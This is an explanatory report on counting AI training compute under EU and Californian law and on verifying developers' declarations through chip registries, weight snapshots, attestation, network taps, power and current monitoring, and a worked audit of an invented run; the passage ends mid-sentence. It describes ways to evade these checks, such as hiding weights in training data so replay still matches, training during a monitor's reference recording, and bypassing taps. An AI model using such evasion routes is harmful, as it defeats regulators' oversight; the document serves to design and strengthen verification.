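Under the AI Act, cumulative compute includes the work of making a model more capable before its release, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, but the guidelines also contain a list of exceptions:

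| Source of the model's abilities | Does the Commission count it? |
|---|---|
| Training of earlier weights that the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model used for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |

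The exception for teachers is very large. Suppose a developer uses a private teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, to generate a trillion tokens of text. Generating text needs only the prediction part of the calculation, at two operations per parameter per token, so it takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on that text takes another 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

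| What the total includes | Total for the student |
|---|---|
| Only the student's training | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| The student's training and the teacher's writing | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Both of these and the teacher's own training | 3.9 × 10^25 |

The Commission would use the middle figure, and the student would be far below the threshold. If the text were publicly accessible, it would use the lowest figure. But if the developer made the student by cutting down the teacher's weights and training them further, the Commission would also count the teacher's training, which would put the same small model well above the threshold. It is hard to see why copying the teacher's weights should add so much more to the count than copying its behaviour.

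Reinforcement learning also shows why the number of training tokens can be a poor guide to compute. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on one trillion of them. By 6ND, that training takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but writing the attempts takes another 2 × 10^24. The total is over four times the figure for training alone. The Commission's annex doesn't name such attempts, but they fit its rule on private synthetic data, so a careful provider should count them.

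According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's shorter definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The definition doesn't mention teachers or synthetic data, so on a plain reading the student in the example would count for 4.8 × 10^22, about an 800th of the broadest total.

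### The case for a narrow count

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, the large initial run. They saw no empirical basis for a threshold that also includes later stages, because scaling laws, which relate compute to a model's performance, are based on pre-training compute. They added that many companies may fine-tune the same model, and that calculating a new total each time would be impractical. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of.

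The last point is weaker now because developers put much more compute into reinforcement learning, and a rule that ignored it could miss a large part of the work. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The practical point still holds for companies that make small changes to somebody else's model.

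The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, published advice on counting compute in 2024, and Heim and Koessler recommended following it. According to Casper and colleagues, the advice allows reasonable estimates and excludes openly available resources and the training of teacher models from the count.

### The case for a broad count

Casper and colleagues object most strongly to compute figures that leave out teacher models, an omission they call the "distillation loophole". For example, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 doesn't include the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used as one of V3's teachers. They would count all the compute a developer uses to produce the finished system, including abandoned branches and repeated calculations, because a developer can exploit any narrower definition.

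One of their two main exceptions is for resources that anyone can get for free. If the teacher in the example were somebody else's open model, they would leave out its training compute, since the model's provenance may be hard to establish and everyone has access to it. Regulators might still count the training compute of a model that the developer itself released shortly beforehand, perhaps within six months. Otherwise a developer could release a half-finished model and continue training it with the count reset to zero.

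The other exception is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data. A developer shouldn't have to worry that safety work will push its model over a threshold. But much safety work also makes a model more useful, so Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify each exemption in a form that others can audit.

Casper and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines counted the compute used to train teacher models, so the Commission seemed to agree with them at the time. The final version, published in July 2025, lists that training among the exceptions. The Commission says the list may change as technology develops.

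Casper and colleagues have the better argument on private teachers. A compute threshold is meant to find models that deserve a closer look, and a student model that learned from a very capable teacher may deserve one even if its own training used little compute. But broad counting goes too far if it includes every failed experiment, because a laboratory's research often serves several models and nobody can say how much belongs to each.

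A broad count is also harder to verify. An auditor can replay a training step and compare the result, but a discarded sample leaves no trace in the finished weights. The developer could generate 100 samples, keep 10 and report 20, and an auditor who replayed the training would find nothing wrong.

### What to write in the record

Casper and colleagues propose an itemised account instead of a single total. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation, and explain any estimates or omissions. They also want a separate threshold for money spent, since text written by people is expensive but takes no compute. Machine-written text may take a lot of compute even though it is cheap. Invoices can also help when the compute is unknown, for example when a developer buys answers from another company's model.

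An itemised account would work well with a training record, because a regulator could add up whichever items its law includes. The same record could support a narrow figure in California and a broader one in Europe. It would need at least these entries:

| Entry | Use in the calculation | Existing records |
|---|---|---|
| Model design, parameters used per token and number format | Operations per token | Open-1B publishes them |
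| Tokens in every step, and whether the update was kept | Total tokens and discarded work | Open-1B's data and step hashes allow a count; Training Witnesses fingerprints the data |
| Hashes of the training state before and after each step | Finding repeated work | Open-1B and Training Witnesses |
| Source of the starting weights | Compute from earlier runs | Open-1B publishes the random seed |
| Type of chip, hours and measured utilization | Upper limit on operations | Gensyn reports them, but replay can't confirm the hours |
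| Text generated for training, including discarded text | Synthetic data and reinforcement learning | Neither system records the work of generating it |
| Teacher models and their own training records | Distillation | Neither system has this entry |
| Purpose of each activity | Deciding what the law leaves out | Neither system has a full account |

Open-1B comes closest to a complete record, partly because its history is simple. Gensyn trained it from random weights on public datasets, without reinforcement learning, so the missing entries hardly affect its compute total. The same entries could greatly change the total for most leading models.

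Hashes could link the separate records in a model's training history. The student's record would include the final hash of the teacher's record, and the record of the synthetic data would name the model that generated it. An auditor could then follow the links back and check that nobody had counted the same run twice.

California's governor has ordered state agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and the other a public register of AI auditors. Those auditors will need an agreed method of counting compute before they can check a developer's figure. Heim and Koessler found no standard method in 2024, and the European and Californian definitions still give different totals for the same model.

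## Detecting compute the record leaves out

An agreed counting method helps only with work that appears in the record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) states that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check that a developer's figure is accurate or that the developer has disclosed every relevant run.

### Lower and upper bounds

Someone who pays strangers for training work needs a lower bound on compute, to guard against claims for work that nobody did. If a worker bills for 10^20 operations, the payer wants evidence that the worker did at least that many, and loses nothing if the worker did more.

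A regulator who enforces a threshold has the opposite problem, because a developer who wants to stay under 10^25 FLOP has no reason to invent extra work but might leave some out. The regulator therefore needs evidence that puts an upper bound on the developer's compute.

Even a ledger in which every step is proved gives only a lower bound on the compute used. Suppose a developer posts every step of a run with a valid cryptographic proof, other evidence rules out phantom computations, and the steps add up to 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The regulator then knows that the developer used at least that much compute. If the developer trained the model for another 4 × 10^24 FLOP in a different building after the last recorded step, the true total is above the European threshold even though every proof is valid. More proofs can only raise the proven total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power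 Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that mining with useful work also gives only a lower bound.

An upper bound has to start from the hardware, because a chip can do only so many operations in a day:

undeclared compute ≤ what all the chips could have done − what the verified work took up.

Suppose the developer has 10,000 H100 chips, each running at 40% of its rated 10^15 operations per second. The verified run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would keep them all busy for about 23 days. If the regulator is asking about a 90-day period, that leaves 67 days, in which the chips could do another 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The proofs account for only the 23 days, so the regulator needs evidence of what the chips were doing for the rest of the period. It also needs evidence of whether the developer has any other chips.

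### Counting the chips

A chip registry lists the serial number, owner and location of every AI chip. New chips are fairly easy to register because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An agreement could require these companies to track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

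Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI could match only 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

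Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. With its chips running at 40% of rated speed, a site at that limit would pass the European threshold in 29 days and the Californian one in 290. Whistleblowers, building permits and electricity records can help find smaller sites, but these employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls.

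In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds two groups of chips that a registry could easily miss. Smuggled chips may not appear in any sales record, and governments may refuse to declare the chips in their military data centres.

### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check what registered chips have been used for:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) pauses the chip, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory, and records a hash of the copy.
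2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, with its data, settings and checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks registered chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and collects the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the record of the run that led to those weights. The inspector then confirms, by replay or a similar test, that it does lead to them.

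Ordinary replay tests whether the developer's record is correct, while Shavit's inspector starts with a chip and tests whether the record covers what that chip was doing. In the toy model, the declared run took the weight from 1 to 2.6 and then to 2.92, so the developer would have to explain a weight of 1.7 if an inspector found it on one of the chips.

Inventing a training history for a single weight of 1.7 would be easy. A real snapshot contains millions of weights or more, and Shavit thinks it plausible that nobody could find a second convincing history that produces all of them. This is a conjecture, and one reason for caution is that the security claims of early proof-of-learning were broken.

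The inspector needs to find only one incriminating chip from each large run. For example, suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s trains a model with twice the compute allowed by a limit of about 10^25 FLOP. Only snapshots from the second half of the run would show that it broke the limit. At full rated speed, that half would occupy 314 chips for a year, or 0.3% of the total. About 95% of those chips would have at least one snapshot from the past month. Each random check therefore has about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence, and 771 checks over the year give a 90% chance of finding some.

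| Limit on training compute | Checks per year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | too few chips for such a run | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. With the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI counted, the same calculation gives about 470 inspectors, still a modest number for an international agency.

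The larger difficulty is that the guarantee would not cover every chip. Chips used for training also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for firmware to tell these jobs from training, so some chips would need an exemption. Many chips already in use also lack the security features that the scheme requires.

### Attestation and meters on the chip

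A snapshot is useful only if the chip runs the firmware that takes it. Hardware attestation can check this. The chip hashes its own firmware and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An inspector compares the hash with that of the approved version. In Shavit's scheme, the manufacturer would approve only versions that take snapshots, and the chip would not run any others.

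Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat these protections, and a data-centre owner has that access. The scheme relies on physical inspections because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide.

Attestation could also support a direct upper bound. A trustworthy meter on the chip would count every operation, including those outside declared runs. According to Ansari, H100s already have counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari also describes a proposal by the researcher Petrie to build thousands of tiny security circuits into each chip to count down an allowance of authorised computation. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

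No working prototype of such a meter exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have one. Even if chipmakers had started in 2026, regulators could not rely on these meters until the early 2030s.

### Network taps

A network tap, like the cable device that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose against phantom computations, can also help an inspector find omitted work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes such a system. The developer stores the data and calculations behind the traffic and commits to them. The inspector later picks some at random, and the developer enters the originals into a secure computer that both sides have examined. This computer repeats the calculations and releases only a result in an agreed format, so the inspector doesn't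 see the weights.

The tap records traffic whether or not the developer has declared the job that produced it. If no declared calculation reproduces a piece of traffic, the inspector has found something missing from the record.

A tap on the cables can't detect calculations that stay inside one server. This gap is small by itself, since eight H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would do only about 10^23 FLOP in a year, a hundredth of the European threshold. A cable that bypasses the tap is a more serious problem, so inspectors would have to check the building's wiring more than once.

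### Measuring power

An inspector can also meter a data centre's electricity without trusting anything inside the computers. Converting the reading into a number of operations is harder, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values and the chip's settings. Suppose the declared work could have used between 70 and 100 units of electricity, and the meter shows 100. The declared work may have used all 100, or it may have used 70 while undeclared work used the other 30.

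Kimpson and colleagues measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips. They report the largest amount of hidden work consistent with a reading, as a fraction of the operations the machine could have done in the declared number format.

| Evidence | Hidden work, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| Power reading alone, worst case | up to 1.16 |
| Amount that an adversarial test managed to hide | at least 0.41 |
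| Power reading with the strictest additional conditions | up to 0.059 |

The worst case is above 1 because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. A power reading alone therefore gives a very weak upper bound. The bound becomes much tighter if, among other conditions, the inspector can rerun the declared work and measure the power it needs. Replay alone gives only a lower bound, but combined with a power reading it helps produce an upper one. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

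### Recognising undeclared work from its current

An inspector can look for patterns in a chip's electrical current that don't match the declared work, instead of counting operations. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 recordings of 17 models during training and inference (answering requests), which can serve as examples for a program that tells training from inference.

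Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of chip and probe but trained the detector only on current recorded while the chip was idle or doing declared inference, with no examples of prohibited work. The detector then flagged any five-second window of new recordings that looked different.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training Kimpson had disguised. In a test of continuous monitoring, an alarm required three flagged windows out of five. The monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

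All of this depends on an honest reference recording. If the recording leaves out some of the permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms when that work runs, which alerts the inspector to the problem. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training, and because it also raises no alarms during declared work, it would look like a working monitor. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording. They should also run known training to check that it triggers the alarm, although a monitor that passes this test might still miss training that looks more like the declared work.

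The detection results are impressive, but they come from one chip and one model with 168 million parameters. The false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks, because the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours and ran inference for less than half an hour. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. An alarm also means only that the work doesn't match the declaration, so ordinary work unrelated to AI can trigger one. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on such work.

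A single meter for a whole data centre would avoid thousands of separate alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks the regular rhythm of training steps in a site's total power use. It detected training hidden among declared inference, but only in simulated power data.

### Accounting for a company's whole fleet

Two proposals from November 2026 would have each company account for all of its chips, instead of only its large training runs. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for improving their models, for safety research and for serving customers. This is meant to let companies slow AI development and prove that they are doing so. Outside auditors would check that the visible compute is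 divided as reported and that the company has no hidden compute. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, except switching the chips off, needs the check for hidden compute, because a company could otherwise break the rules on chips that nobody monitors.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how such a report could work. A company would log every job with its chip-hours, chip type and time. A research job's entry would also list its owner, code and data, and any other jobs it started. AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, estimate how long chips stood idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, 64% of compute goes to research on more capable models and 19% to serving customers.

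Because idle time is one of the categories, the entries should add up to the fleet's total chip-hours. An auditor who knows how many chips the company has can check whether any chip-hours are missing. A record of a single training run has no such total to check against.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to withstand companies that want to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6%. Nobody has tested such a system, and they write in the blog version that they are "not very confident in any given detail". Their proposed limit would allow 15% of compute for research on more capable models. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, but the audit could still confirm a large cut from 64%.

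### What a few per cent can hide

A 6% error is more serious for a threshold on a single model. At its rated speed, an H100 could do about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The table shows how much work could be hidden if chips like the H100 had the same margins.

| Unexplained share of capacity | 1,000 chips for a year | 100,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (power reading under the strictest conditions) | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
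| 6% (estimated audit error) | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

With 1,000 chips, either method could show that the hidden work was well below the European threshold. With 100,000 chips, the unexplained share alone could exceed both the European and the Californian thresholds. Real chips would run below their rated speed, but even at 40% of it the hidden work could reach 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, over seven times the European threshold. The same percentage error therefore gives the weakest assurance about the largest developers, which regulators care about most.

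If methods are combined, a developer would have to hide the same job from the auditors, the meters and the network taps. This should reduce the margin, though nobody has measured by how much.

### What a shared ledger would add

A shared ledger would be most useful for the chip registry. Suppose a chipmaker posts the serial numbers of a million chips it has shipped, and its customers post the serial numbers of the chips they have received. If only 985,000 match, the regulator knows to look for the other 15,000. Running at 40% of rated speed, 15,000 H100s would pass the European threshold in about 19 days. The same check would work for rented chips, since the cloud company and the customer could each post the hours used. The check fails if the two parties collude, or if the chipmaker never lists the chips.

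As with training records, a regulator's own database would be enough within one country, while rival governments have more reason to share a ledger. In one version of Shavit's snapshot scheme, each chip sends its hashes to a central server that the inspectors trust and waits for a reply before it continues. A ledger run by both governments could replace that server.

For fleet-wide reports, a company could commit to its job log before the audit, as a developer does with checkpoints. But any job it never logged would be missing from the committed log. Finding that job would still take a physical measurement, an inspection or a discrepancy with somebody else's records.

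### Training across many sites

Training spread over many small sites weakens rules based on large clusters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, recommend that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, monitor the kinds of jobs those customers run and share information with one another. A regulator could then add up one customer's use across several providers. Ansari describes a related proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Kryś and colleagues also suggest building controls into the chips. They found that work on customer checks and monitoring was progressing too slowly.

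Barnett considers measures for sites that no inspector monitors. Governments could limit the total chip memory at such a site, or lower the size threshold for compulsory monitoring. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or give the job to intelligence agencies. Lowering the size threshold seems the most dependable of these, but it would bring many more businesses under inspection. Barnett warns that a capable adversary might evade the internet providers' checks.

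The limit would also have to keep falling. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 10^24 in two years.

### Can anyone verify that a record is complete?

Sceptics point to the gap between these proposals and working systems. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers an agreement that would let data centres run existing models but not train new ones. Its author would be confident that the agreement substantially slowed training only if verification met at least one of three standards. The first is a proof of work, or of what is in a chip's memory, that accounts for over 95% of computation. The second is wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, and the third is rechecking outputs so thoroughly that almost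 no hidden information could leave. The author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

The first standard would turn a lower bound into an upper one, since a chip shown to have spent 95% of its capacity on declared work has only 5% left. But for 100,000 H100s running at rated speed for a year, that 5% is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The standard would slow training across an industry, but it might therefore be too loose to enforce a threshold on one model.

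Supporters answer that verification doesn't have to be perfect. The network-tap system described in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is meant to make evasion "either very likely to be caught, or too small to be consequential". Ansari likewise recommends hardware that reveals tampering over hardware that nobody can tamper with, and compares this to nuclear inspections. Amodo, which supplied the equipment for Kimpson's recordings, also cites the nuclear precedent in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It wants an independent team to attack the proposed systems and publish the results, including failures. That would be valuable because developers have so far tested most of these methods themselves.

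The supporters' case is strongest for chips in known buildings, where inspectors can combine several kinds of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such controls to be technically sufficient, partly because inspectors can have the power cut off if doubts remain. Meters and taps can't reach chips in unknown buildings, which is where the sceptics have their strongest case. Intelligence work and sales records can show that a large hidden site is unlikely, but they don't put a firm upper limit on hidden compute.

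Agreements that ban training altogether might be easier to check than those that allow a limited amount. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) considers it easier to confirm that chips only run approved models than to verify a limit on training, but cautions against putting all efforts into the easier task. Both approaches need a way to deal with undeclared computation.

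David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judges that the technical tools are not yet ready to use. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

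## A worked audit of a declared run

A regulator would probably need several of these methods to judge a single training run. The run, developer and auditor below are invented.

| The developer declares | |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion |
| Steps | 1 million, of 15 million tokens each |
| Hardware | 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days |
| Training compute, by C = 6ND | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |

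The size is realistic. *Apertus* (2025) describes a model with 70 billion parameters that Swiss public institutions trained on the same number of tokens as the declared run. The run's declared compute is 10% below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Before training, the developer posted commitments to the model's design, data and random seed on a ledger. After every step, it posted a hash of the weights and optimizer averages. It saved the full state only every 250 steps, the interval that *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) reports for Apertus. The software settings make results exactly repeatable on the same kind of chip, so the auditor can rerun steps on that kind of chip and compare hashes.

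### What the ledger entries justify

The million hashes take up 32 megabytes. An auditor can conclude from them only that the developer posted them in this order, by these times, and that nobody has altered them since.

The auditor can also confirm that 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 is 9 × 10^24, but that only checks the developer's multiplication. A million random strings would look the same on the ledger. The model's size, the number of tokens, the hardware and the 30-day duration are still only declared.

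### Replaying 300 steps

The auditor first regenerates the starting weights from the seed and compares their hash with the first entry. The auditor also hashes the released model and compares the result with the last entry. If the released model's hash doesn't match the last entry, the developer may have kept training after the record ended.

The audit then replays 300 steps, chosen using a random number that nobody could have known before the last entry was made. Each step takes 9 × 10^18 FLOP, so replaying all 300 takes 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.03% of the run's compute. Eighty chips could do this in about a day.

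Preparing for the replay takes far more computation than the replay itself. The developer kept only every 250th state, so it must rerun about 125 steps on average to recreate the state before each chosen step. For 300 chosen steps, that comes to about 3.7% of the run. The auditor could avoid most of this work by choosing steps during training, while the developer still has the recent states.

If all 300 hashes match, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the sampling formula, that at least 99% of the steps are correct, and therefore that the recorded training took at least 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This rules out the possibility that the developer invented a large part of the run.

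The audit doesn't rule out training that the developer never recorded or tampering with a few steps. If ten steps were false, the auditor had only a 0.3% chance of picking one of them.

The declared procedure could be deceptive. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a developer who hides finished weights in the training data and writes code that copies them into the model. Every replay would match, because the auditor would be running the same code. They suggest requiring the code to follow the ordinary structure of training, with separate functions for the prediction, the gradient and the update, so that the auditor can swap in a gradient function known to be correct.

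### Comparing chip-hours

To look for unrecorded work, the auditor compares the time the chips were available with the time the declared run needed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Baker and colleagues give the formula:

chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization).

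Suppose the developer reports a utilization of 40%, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second on each H100. The run then needed 9 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600), or 6.25 million chip-hours. But 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, which leaves 0.95 million unexplained. At the same speed, those hours could hold

950,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Added to the declared run, that makes 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

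The two estimates of training compute differ by 15%, which is small for this kind of comparison. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, note that the two counting methods can differ by a factor of two, and suggest treating a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The difference matters here only because the run is so close to the threshold.

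The developer needs to explain only part of the gap. With all 10,000 chips treated as one cluster, the month has 720 hours, the run needed 625, and 95 are unexplained. Crossing the threshold would take another 10^24 FLOP, or about 69 hours of work. If the developer can show that the cluster was idle for 26 of the 95 hours, too little time remains to cross the threshold.

That assumes any hidden work ran no faster than the declared work. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so hidden 8-bit work could cross the threshold in 35 hours. A cautious auditor would therefore want evidence for about 60 idle hours.

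The comparison also assumes that the declared run used these chips. If the developer ran it elsewhere, all 720 hours were free for other work.

### Innocent explanations

Hardware failures are the most obvious explanation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, with more than 90% of the time spent on useful training. A 10% loss would account for 72 hours of the invented month, and the largest possible total would fall to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a system that kept 9,600 chips training usefully for 97% of three months. A 3% loss would account for only 22 hours, and the total could still just exceed the threshold. So the auditor can't use a typical failure rate to determine whether the run exceeded the threshold.

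Crash reports and the job scheduler's logs would show when the cluster stopped. After a crash, the run goes back to its last saved state, so the logs should also show the repeated steps. However, the developer writes those logs, and a pause in the ledger entries shows only that no declared step finished. Electricity meters on the servers are better evidence. The Llama 3 paper notes that when a job stops, tens of thousands of chips can cut their power use together. A real stop should be easy to see on a meter, while hidden training would keep the power high.

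Meters would also show whether chips were idle between jobs, but the developer's own chip-hour total may not, because developers don't always count idle time. *Apertus* reports about 6 million chip-hours for its largest model, excluding failures, downtime and loading.

Another possibility is that the training ran slowly. Coles and colleagues found that speeds in early Apertus runs varied a lot, partly because other users' jobs competed for the same storage. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that competing tasks and network faults slow training by about 35% on average.

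The auditor can test this by timing the cluster. At 40% utilization, a step takes 2.25 seconds, and at 35% it takes 2.57. A thousand steps on all 10,000 chips would take about 40 minutes. The developer could deliberately slow the test down, so the auditor should also compare the result with others' results on similar hardware. If the cluster takes 2.25 seconds per step in the test but the original entries appeared steadily every 2.57 seconds, something else may have been sharing the chips.

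The developer might also say that some chips were answering users' questions. Billing records and request logs would support this, and the auditor could rerun a random sample of the answers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security hardware that would produce a receipt for every job, so that their total could be compared with the data centre's capacity. The auditor would still need to know where the answers went, because generating private training text looks much like serving users, but the Commission counts it as training compute.

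Finally, the developer may have discarded some training work. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes restarting the first stage of training for a smaller model because the learning rate was too high and the launch scripts had missed part of the data. Erben and colleagues would leave discarded branches out of the total. Before accepting this explanation, the auditor should ask for the abandoned run's record, replay some of it, and check that none of its weights ended up in the released model.

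An honest developer may find all this hard to document. The logged runs in *Apertus 1.5* account for about 2 million of the about 9 million chip-hours allocated. Engineers keep logs to fix problems, so the entries may not add up to the allocated hours unless someone plans for an audit.

### If utilization was 35%

At 35% utilization, the declared run needs 7.14 million chip-hours, and almost nothing is left over.

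| Average utilization | Chip-hours needed | Chip-hours left over | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.33 million | None | The declared run doesn't fit |
| 35% | 7.14 million | 0.06 million | 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40% | 6.25 million | 0.95 million | 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 55% | 4.55 million | 2.65 million | 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP |

The declaration is both possible and safely under the threshold only if average utilization was between 34.7% and 38.6%. If utilization was lower, the developer must have used more chips or time than it declared, and if it was higher, the chips could have done enough hidden work to cross the threshold.

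All four rows are plausible. Apertus ran at about 30%, judging by the speed Coles and colleagues report, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites 55.2% for a run on 12,288 chips. An auditor who accepted the developer's figure would let the developer decide the result of the audit.

Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a high utilization, so that a developer can't gain hidden capacity by running more efficiently than the auditor expects. They acknowledge that this can raise false alarms. If the auditor assumes 55%, an honest developer who ran at 35% would seem to have 2.65 million spare chip-hours. To address this, they propose estimating the best utilization achievable in practice for that kind of work and, if necessary, helping the developer reach it. For a run this close to the threshold, a timing test and meter readings would be far more useful than replaying another few hundred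 steps.

The European Commission allows a 30% margin on reported compute, so a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 is still within the margin at 1.04 × 10^25. That would excuse an honest misjudgement, but hardly a job that the developer knew about and left out. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, so it doesn't have to resolve a difference of a few per cent in the compute count before acting.

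### Methods and claims

The table compares the methods on the four claims a reader might want a training record to support. The chip-hour figures assume 40% utilization.

| Method | The entries are unaltered | The updates are correct | The compute is as stated | Nothing relevant is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entries | Yes | No | No | No |
| Regenerating the starting weights | No | Starting point only | No | Rules out earlier training hidden in those weights |
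| Replaying 300 random steps | No | At least 99% of steps, with 95% confidence | At least 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Replaying or proving every step | No | Yes | At least 9 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Comparing chip-hours | No | No | At most 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP on these chips, at the declared precision | Limits what these chips could hide |
| Power meters and network taps | No | No | Can lower that limit | Can reveal undeclared work on these chips |
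| Chip registry and inspections | No | No | No | Can reveal other chips |

### Wording the verdict

"The run passed the audit" would be misleading, because a reader could take it as support for all four claims. "We found no undeclared training" is no better if the auditor only replayed recorded steps, since replay could never have found any. A useful verdict separates what the auditor confirmed, what the auditor inferred and what the auditor took on trust. If the timing test gave 40% and the developer had no meter readings, it might read:

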